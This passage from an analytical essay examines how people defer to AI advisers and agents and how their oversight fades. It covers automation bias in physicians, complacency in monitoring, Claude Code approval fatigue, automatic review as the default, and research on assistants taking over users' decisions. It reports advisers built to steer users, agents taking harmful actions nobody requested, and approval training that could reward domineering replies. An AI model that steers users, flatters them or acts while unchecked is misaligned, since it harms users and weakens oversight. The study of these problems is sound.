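Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that is usually right. They also note that people normally give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way toward an adviser's view. Their participants had little knowledge to weigh against the advice, which may be why they behaved so differently.

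### Doctors who follow advice and doctors who ignore it

Doctors' own knowledge only partly protects them from deferring to a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. This is automation bias, since the radiologists had the evidence in the image.

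Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

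Other studies found that doctors defer too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average performance, and they frequently overrode it when it was confident. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

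*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics. Researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. They could not tell the two sets apart and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Doctors responsible for a patient in front of them may rely more on their own judgment than participants in an experiment do.

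Deference is therefore far from automatic. The results may be mixed partly because doctors who have already formed an opinion tend to keep it, whereas the analysts in the coin-flip trial usually heard the agent's view first. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the analysts also gave up 60 percent of their existing opinions when the agent disagreed. Claude Code had also been doing the analysis alongside them, which may have made its opinions harder to set aside than a suggestion attached to a scan.

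### Whether it is sensible to follow a good adviser

When an adviser is more accurate than the people it advises, and they can't easily tell which of its answers are wrong, they do best to accept them all. The doctors who ignored a better diagnostician erred by deferring too little. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational."

The paper's results support this more than the name suggests. In the first experiment, people with access to the AI solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, averaged over its right and wrong answers, compared with 46 percent for people without it. If they had used it the same way whatever its accuracy, access would have helped them as long as the AI was right more than 36 percent of the time. The benefit disappeared when people received rewards and feedback. They solved 63 percent with the AI and 64 percent without, because they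 had become good enough at the puzzles that an AI with a 50 percent success rate was little help.

Participants also based their expectations on ordinary chatbots, which are right much more often than the ones in these experiments. Trusting the experimental chatbots was an understandable mistake, since researchers had secretly made them unreliable. The experiments show that people can fail to notice bad advice, but not that deferring makes them worse off in daily life.

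The coin-flip design avoids this objection, at least on the question of who decided. An adviser's opinion is worth following to the extent that it points toward the better option, and an opinion chosen by a coin flip doesn't. The agent's accuracy therefore can't explain why the analysts sided with it 86 percent of the time. They would have sided with the opposite opinion about as often if the coin had landed the other way.

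The analysts' deference may have been reasonable, since they didn't know about the coin and had reason to think that a capable agent would have sound views on statistical methods. If both options are defensible, taking the one on offer to save effort may even be sensible. In the rule for delegating, the analyst and the agent are then equally accurate, so the expected loss is zero and deferring is worthwhile if it saves more effort than *v*. But whether the farmers kept their advisory service would depend on which defensible options the analyst chose. A record of accuracy can justify deferring on a question that has a right answer, but it can't make up for the analyst losing the chance to apply her own priorities on a judgment call.

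Sensible deference also depends on noticing when an adviser stops deserving it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers secretly promoted a worse option. They shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, yet 79 to 87 percent of participants called them helpful. The figure for the neutral adviser was 97.5 percent, so people noticed something, but most would not have complained.

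Better design could reduce deference. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own. Both would take more of the user's time and thought, which she may be using the agent to save. Without competition, people could take the extra time, but only if they wanted to.

### What short sessions leave open

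No participant in these experiments stood to lose anything to a competitor who used AI, so deference doesn't require competition. But the experiments don't isolate convenience as the cause, because participants may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use the AI, and people who earn a fixed fee have a reason to finish quickly. The consequences were also small or imaginary. An analyst who advised a real cooperative might have to defend her choices to angry farmers, and so might think harder before making them. On the other hand, people in ordinary life might defer more, because they are often tired or busy and nobody tells them after each decision whether it was right.

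Sessions of about an hour also can't show how deference changes over time. Someone who works with the same agent for a year might learn its leanings and start to correct for them, or she might stop forming her own opinions before asking. Shaw and Nave list this as an open question. In their first experiment, participants' confidence did not fall significantly as the AI gave more wrong answers, which gives some reason to worry.

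## How checking fades when the machine is usually right

People who work with the same machine every day learn that it is usually right and may stop watching it closely, which is called automation complacency. But they may be using their time well, since watching a reliable machine is tedious and rarely turns up a mistake. Checking less is a bad sign only if the skipped checks would have been worth making.

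### Experiments in a simulated cockpit

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a computer flight simulation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which 40 people steered and managed the fuel by hand over four 30-minute sessions. An automated system monitored the gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. For some people the system always caught the same share of faults, and for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at catching what it missed.

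*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment, run with 24 adults. Every ten minutes, 16 faults occurred, each of which made the pointer on one of four gauges drift away from the center. When the system detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The constant system caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9 of the 16, while the variable system alternated between 14 and 9.

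All the participants knew that the system was not completely reliable. After the first 40 minutes, those with the variable system caught more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those with the constant one. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used the constant system improved, but they never caught up with the others.

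It made no significant difference whether the constant system missed two faults or seven. People seem to have relaxed because the machine behaved the same way each time, even when it failed often. But the experiment had only 24 people split among four groups, so it could have missed a real difference.

Complacency also depended on having other things to do. When the 1993 participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught faults very efficiently, however reliable the system was. In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

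None of these participants had a rival, so complacency doesn't require competition. They did have more to watch than they could easily manage, and competition may cause that in a real job. An agency with no competitors could have its staff only monitor the machine, but it probably bought the machine to free them for other work.

### When a check is worth making

A simple rule helps to separate sensible inattention from careless inattention. Checking pays when

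*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* is the time and effort that checking takes.

Suppose a programmer has to decide whether to read each command before an AI agent runs it. A bad command would cost her $500, and reading a command takes 50 cents' worth of her time. If she would catch 17 percent of bad commands, reading is worth her time when more than about 0.6 percent of commands are bad. If her attention fades and she would catch only 5 percent of bad commands, reading is worth her time only when more than 2 percent of commands are bad.

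At an error rate of 1 percent, a check is worth 85 cents to her when she is alert and 25 cents when she isn't. She is right to stop checking in the second case, but only because she has become bad at it. She could also take a break to recover her attention. If that restored it for the next 50 commands, checking them would gain her a net 35 cents each, so the break would be worth taking if it cost less than $17.50.

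A better machine makes fewer errors, and people are worse at spotting rare ones. For that reason, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns that verifying very accurate output can become more expensive. It also cites Bastani and Cachon's finding that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. If the share of bad commands from the programmer's agent falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and her chance of catching one falls from 17 percent to 5 percent, the value of a check drops from $1.70 to 12.5 cents.

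She is still better off with the improved agent, because bad commands now cost her an average of $2.50 per command when she doesn't check, down from $8.30 when she did. Anyone who objects to fading checks has to address the fact that people who check less as machines improve may suffer less harm overall.

Inattention becomes careless when people skip checks that are worth making. If a command could destroy a $50,000 database, reading it is worthwhile even for someone who would catch only 5 percent of bad commands, as long as more than 0.02 percent are bad. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may approve that one just as quickly. She may also misjudge the error rate, because someone who no longer checks stops learning how often the machine fails. If an update makes it worse, she may find out only from the damage. Occasional checks are therefore worth more than the rule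 implies.

The loss may also fall partly on other people. If her customers bear $450 of the $500, checking is in the alert programmer's own interest only when more than 5.9 percent of commands are bad.

People who use AI regularly describe skipping checks both knowingly and without noticing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 of them for *Looks Fine to Me*. The participants generally checked more when the stakes were high and less when the AI had done well before. One skipped checks knowingly and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, but another said they might not notice the lapse when they were really busy. Several did not realize they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

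### Approving commands without reading them

Coding agents provide evidence of the same behavior on a much larger scale. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files, unless they chose otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent and described "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The AI search company Perplexity has reported the same weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

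Most commands are probably safe, so a user who read every one carefully would still approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. That would be sensible, since one bad plan can waste hours of work. But people may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, and they rarely have preferences about routine commands. The gap between the 3 and 39 percent rejection rates therefore overstates the difference in attention.

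Many users have set the agent to ask permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

To test whether people who still see the prompts notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared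 after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people and may not reflect growing complacency. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had hardly any reason to check, because they weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had wrecked the test environment.

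These percentages also combine testers who never read the command with testers who read it and missed the danger. A programmer who stopped to read would probably catch more than 17 percent, so the earlier example understates the value of a careful check. The example describes the glance people give a prompt when they want to get on with their work.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, though it has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check outperforms its customers. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Even so, the difference is hard to explain if people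 in real projects read every prompt carefully.

### Confident programmers who miss errors

Programmers can miss errors even when they try to review an agent's work. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not reveal. Although the researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions, the programmers fixed the error in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result.

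They usually didn't suspect that they had missed anything. In 79 percent of the cases where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at four or five out of five. Those who fixed the error averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, but properly checking code clearly costs much more than the 50 cents it takes to glance at a command.

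A visible failure may have made programmers more careful, but only until the next success. In some tasks the supplied tests failed and a comment pointed out the problem. When the next task contained a hidden error, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. These numbers are very small, however, and overall, programmers detected hidden errors about as often before a visible failure as after one.

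Programmers who described themselves as advanced fixed 57 percent of the hidden errors, compared with 17 percent for beginners, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason to doubt that people become good overseers just by using agents a lot.

### Whether people stop overseeing or oversee differently

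People who no longer approve each step may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work the agent does before it stops), compared with 5 percent for people who had used it for around ten sessions.

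Anthropic concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight" and that they have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something needs correcting. Under the checking rule, this change would often make sense, because there is little reason to approve hundreds of harmless steps if a programmer can test the finished code and undo any mistakes. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible.

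Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) support this reading in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Counting approved prompts would miss most of that effort.

But the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active supervision than it seems. A user who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, while one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if users intervened less often overall. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users may approve each step simply because that is the product's default.

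Many interruptions had nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17 percent. Others interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasized how small the increase in interruptions was. Even experienced users left the agent alone in about 91 percent of turns.

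Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less could be sensible, because a better agent needs less correction. But the success rate doesn't show how many of the remaining errors people caught. To find that out, researchers would have to plant errors in experienced users' own projects, where they have something to lose.

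Other evidence suggests that both readings are partly right. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 42.1 percent said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee had weighed the effort of checking and felt that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI." Another had worried about permission requests at first and then paid less attention, seemingly because they had become familiar.

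Selective supervision works only if people check at the right moments, and they seem to rely on visible signs of trouble to choose them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers readily dealt with errors that the tests exposed but missed most of the hidden ones. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and they treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. A user who trusts plans in this way could study every one and still miss a mistake in how the agent carries it out.

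The agent also influences when people pay attention. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful when the agent detects its own uncertainty. But a user who waits for a question before looking at the work lets the agent decide what she checks, and she is least likely to look when it is confidently wrong.

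### Keeping overseers attentive

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI wears down the abilities that supervision requires, including attention, critical judgment and, over a longer period, skill. They add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce confident summaries that discourage a closer look. This is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened.

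Some of their proposals make people think before they approve. A user could record her own view before she sees the agent's, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" Other proposals save the user's attention for decisions that need it, by limiting the actions that require approval or grouping related ones into a single review. In the tester study, people who had already seen many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands, which gives some support to asking less often. The study did not test whether the same people would do better with fewer prompts.

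Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. Someone who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. The cockpit experiments suggest that the rate of planted errors should vary. People were inattentive even when the system consistently missed 7 of 16 faults, but they did much better when its reliability varied.

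Telling people what they missed may help as well. After the programmers' first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden errors the programmers fixed then rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the study had no comparison group that went without the results. The programmers were still about as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed it, so the feedback did little to improve their judgment of their own work.

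The remedy with the best evidence is giving people some of the work back. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers alternate between doing a task with AI and doing it alone. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* cites earlier research showing that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched people between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control. But both findings come from people operating machines, and someone who writes a program without AI for an afternoon gives up far more convenience than someone who flies by hand for ten minutes.

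Other proposals would change the overseer's job. Mitchell and colleagues would give her regular breaks, share long tasks among several people and stop rewarding her for how much work she approves. They would also choose overseers who don't benefit from approving the output. The 1993 experiments support the idea of changing the job, because people monitored the gauges well when they had nothing else to do. An organization that followed this advice would have to pay people whose main job is to watch a machine that seldom fails.

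Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposals, and they acknowledge several drawbacks. An employer could judge people's performance using records of how carefully they review AI, and people might then learn to appear careful without actually being so. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. Without competition, an organization is free to adopt such a system anyway, but its staff may want to turn it off.

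Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Dissanayake and colleagues' findings on programmers give the reply some support, since frequent users of agents were no better at finding hidden errors.

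Automated checks are the most convenient remedy, because they don't get tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them as a supplement to human review, for properties that don't require judgment. But a good automated check leaves a human reviewer with little to find. In the tester study, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent. At the earlier costs of $500 per bad command and 50 cents per check, adding a reviewer like these testers would save money only if more than about 17 percent of all commands were dangerous. Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though they will have less practice at reviewing.

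## How defaults and user approval make delegation the normal course

Until August 2026, Claude Code users who wanted an automated check to approve the agent's commands had to turn it on. It is now on by default for most users. Since people tend to keep defaults, a setting like this can lead them to delegate without ever choosing to. User approval can have a similar effect if people like being told what to do and developers train assistants to give the replies people like.

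### Why people keep the default

Much of the evidence on defaults comes from pensions and organ donation. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2001 study by Madrian and Shea, which found that employees were 50 percent more likely to join a retirement plan if their employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. In 2003 Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries and found that between 4 and 28 percent of people were organ donors where they had to register, compared with between 86 and almost 100 percent where the law presumed consent unless they opted out.

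Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and decided whether to be donors. The share who chose to donate was 42 percent when the default was not to donate, 82 percent when the default was to donate, and 79 percent when there was no default. Most people apparently favored donation, but the non-donor default kept many of them from choosing it, even though they could have changed it with a click.

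Researchers usually give three reasons for the default effect. Keeping the default takes less effort. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they may treat it as something they already have, so that switching feels like a loss.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. Results varied widely, and in ten sets the default had no clear effect, while in two it made people less likely to choose the option. The effect was larger for consumer purchases and seemed smaller for environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment.

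Two raters also judged how strongly each study's design involved each of the three causes. Defaults had more effect when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but the effort of switching made no detectable difference. That is surprising if people stay with defaults because it is convenient, though few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Governments sometimes do vary this. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarized statement.

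### What defaults achieve in the end

Averages like these may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found no sign that it had inflated their result. But Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), corrected for it across studies of nudges in general, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The plausible range for that group ran from zero to 0.43, so the evidence was inconclusive.

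Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction assumes true effects spread evenly around their average. Since 91 percent of the observed effects were positive, the method must infer many unpublished negative ones to balance them. An analysis without that assumption put the average of the positive effects at 0.37, though it could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.60. Both sides agree that effects differ greatly between nudges, which makes any single average a poor guide to what a particular default will do. Time to think may be one reason they differ, since White's *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) found little or no advantage for the default when people had longer to decide.

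A default can also change what people sign up for without changing much else. Choi, Laibson and colleagues' *For Better or for Worse* (2001) found strong inertia among employees in automatic pension plans. After three years, half were still contributing at the default rate and only to the default fund. But many employees whose firms did not enroll them joined anyway. In one comparison from NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, their participation rose from about 25 percent after a month to 80 percent after 20 months.

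*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tracked savings for longer than the early studies did. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. The policies raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income, whereas methods like those of the early studies would have given an estimate of 2.6 percent. People who left a firm cashed out 42 percent of their balances. Some plans also raised contributions automatically unless employees objected, and in a sample of 21 such plans, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase.

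The results for organ donation are similarly modest. According to the Max Planck Society's *Organ donation*, deceased donations did not increase after Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales switched to presumed consent. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults* found a small rise in countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, but it could be due to chance. The University of Nottingham (2025), whose researchers took part in that work, reported that the policy may also reduce living donations. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) is more favorable to presumed consent, but treats it as one factor among many and stresses investment in hospitals. A registered donor's organs still go unused if the family refuses or no surgical team is available.

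Defaults favoring AI won't necessarily fade in the same way. Pension defaults take money out of people's pay, which gives them a continuing reason to opt out, while a default that hands work to a machine saves them effort every day. People who dislike it can opt out, but those with no strong view have no reason to. Some of those who start without it will probably choose it later, like the employees who eventually joined their pension plans.

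### How automatic approval became the default

The events at Anthropic fit this account, because users began to delegate approval before the company changed the default. Many who had been approving nearly every prompt found ways to avoid being asked. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The share who had written rules to let commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

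The 62 percent includes people who turned off approval for a single harmless command, so it overstates how many had given up on approval altogether. But it shows that users were moving away from human review while the default still favored it. At the payroll company Gusto, fatigue from permission prompts was leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely, so the company adopted the automated check.

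Anthropic announced the new default on August 7, 2026, and applied it from August 14 to new sessions on its individual and team plans. Large organizations still had to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On October 22, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team plans. Programmers had adopted automatic review to avoid interruptions, and this change would extend it to people using Claude for other work.

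All three causes of the default effect favor the new setting. Anthropic recommends it, citing the study in which the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. New users have never used any other setting. Switching back takes only a keystroke, but the user then has to answer the prompts, which may number in the hundreds each day. A study that measures only how hard it is to switch would miss this later effort.

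Existing users had some protection from the change. Anyone who had fixed a different default kept it, and others who had chosen one might be asked once whether they wanted to switch. Administrators could turn automatic review off for a whole organization or impose it, as the health company Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees. For those employees, the decision may have been made for someone else's convenience.

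The change also restored some oversight. Automatic review sets aside the broad rules that many users had written to let commands through, and checks those commands. It also returns approval to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The new default meant more delegation for users who had been reading every command, but it restored review for those who had stopped checking altogether.

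Personal agents are bringing delegation to a wider public. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) describes agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects.

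These people chose to sign up, so the default effect doesn't explain the numbers, and some may never use their accounts. But once a user connects her email account to an agent that acts on its own initiative, the default changes for every later message. The agent may send a reply unless she stops it, whereas before, no reply went out unless she wrote one.

### Conversations that people like

Even an assistant that only talks can take over a decision if someone asks it what to do. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from December 12 to 19, 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the models' ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

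The researchers measured the potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment they had defined, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000 a day.

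With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 percent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 percent for health and for society and culture. It was below 1 percent for software, which made up about 40 percent of use. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues found people least willing to delegate emotional matters, but those who do bring them to an assistant sometimes delegate a great deal, and some have asked whether to shower or eat first.

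The users mostly initiated this themselves. They asked for verdicts on their partners, requested scripts and accepted them with replies such as "perfect." They rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm less often than potential harm. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell the assistant.

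The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025 to see whether the problem was growing. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The increase followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the releases can't fully explain it because it took place over several months.

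The rate rose partly because users brought up high-risk topics more often, but it also rose within those topics. People may have come to trust the assistant with more personal problems. Or, as models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that people in general are deferring more.

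Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment and was consistent across topics. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users' values or actions had actually been distorted, probably because those cases were often identified through expressions of regret.

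So people approved of the assistant's influence at the time and disapproved once they noticed a bad result. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a reply that left the question for them to answer. They may have liked the sympathy and tolerated the instructions. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer," in which case the assistant was giving people what they wanted.

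### How training on approval could produce assistants that decide more

Approval can change an assistant's behavior through training. Developers ask people which replies are better and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict their judgments. They then train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer getting a firm answer over being asked what they value, the assistant can learn to give firm answers instead of asking, even though nobody intended to make it more controlling.

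Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to leave her husband. In 30 percent of its replies the assistant tells her what to do, and in the rest it helps her work out what she wants. Suppose also that the preference model always scores the first kind of reply higher. If the developer uses the model to pick the better of two replies, she will be told what to do 51 percent of the time. If it picks the best of eight, that rises to 94 percent, even though her question and the range of replies the assistant can write stay the same.

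Sharma and colleagues ran this test on a real preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which an assistant might take over, and kept the 360 that most often drew replies in which it did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model chose from larger and larger sets of these replies.

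Picking the reply that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that training on approval steadily makes assistants more domineering. A preference model that also rewards honesty and avoiding harm may partly offset what users like in the moment. But because the share did not fall substantially either, an assistant that already tended to take over would have kept doing so. The test used invented conversations, and the AI that graded the replies sometimes treated similar ones differently.

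Developers also train assistants on written principles and on examples produced by other models, so user ratings are only one influence, and their weight varies by developer. A developer that relied heavily on thumbs-up ratings would reward the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged. If it asked users a month later instead, it might learn which messages they regretted sending.

### Users may have no rivals, but suppliers do

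Competition can contribute to delegation even when a tired user freely clicks "don't ask again," because the company that makes the button has competitors. It may change defaults and flatter users to avoid losing business to them. Evidence that users willingly accept the result would therefore not show that convenience had produced it.

Anthropic's announcement of the new default gives this objection some support. Anthropic compares automatic review with a similar mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and reports that 5.83 percent of simulated attacks succeeded against Codex and none against Anthropic's own latest models. It also reports that customers who adopted automatic review submitted about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic also stopped charging most users for the extra computing the check requires. A company with no competitors would have less reason to advertise these results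 or absorb the cost.

The users may have been competing too. Many of them program for a living, and some may have turned off prompts because their colleagues were getting more done. The 25 percent figure doesn't show how much difference the setting made, since busy programmers may be more likely to adopt it. Claude Code is therefore a poor example of delegation without competition. The relationship conversations are a better one, because few people who asked an assistant whether to leave a partner were trying to keep up with anyone.

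Comparing a monopolist with a competing company that serves the same kind of users helps isolate the effect of user preferences. Suppose a typical user would pay $5 a month to get rid of approval prompts, and the automated check that replaces them costs the supplier $1. A company with competitors has to offer the check or risk losing customers. A monopolist wouldn't lose them to a rival, but it could raise its price by up to $5 and keep up to $4 of that. Both have a reason to make the change. They differ mainly in that the monopolist can wait with less risk. A three-month delay for more safety tests would cost it up to $12 per user, whereas a competing company might lose the user for good.

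Whether a monopolist would encourage people to delegate as much as possible depends on how it charges. If it charges for each task, it gains when people delegate more. If it charges a flat fee, each extra task uses computing power without adding revenue, so it might prefer customers who pay but rarely use the service. It would also have less need to flatter its users, because they could stop using its assistant but could not switch to a competitor's. But users who disliked its default would have no alternative product, and its assistant's leanings would reach every user.

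A public supplier would have no profit to protect, but its users would still complain about prompts asking them to make decisions. If its managers reported user satisfaction to a minister, they would have a reason to train the assistant on user approval. A legislature could instead require the assistant to leave certain decisions to people, and the supplier could comply without losing customers to a less scrupulous company. This requirement would need political support even though people would find the service more tiresome than it had to be.

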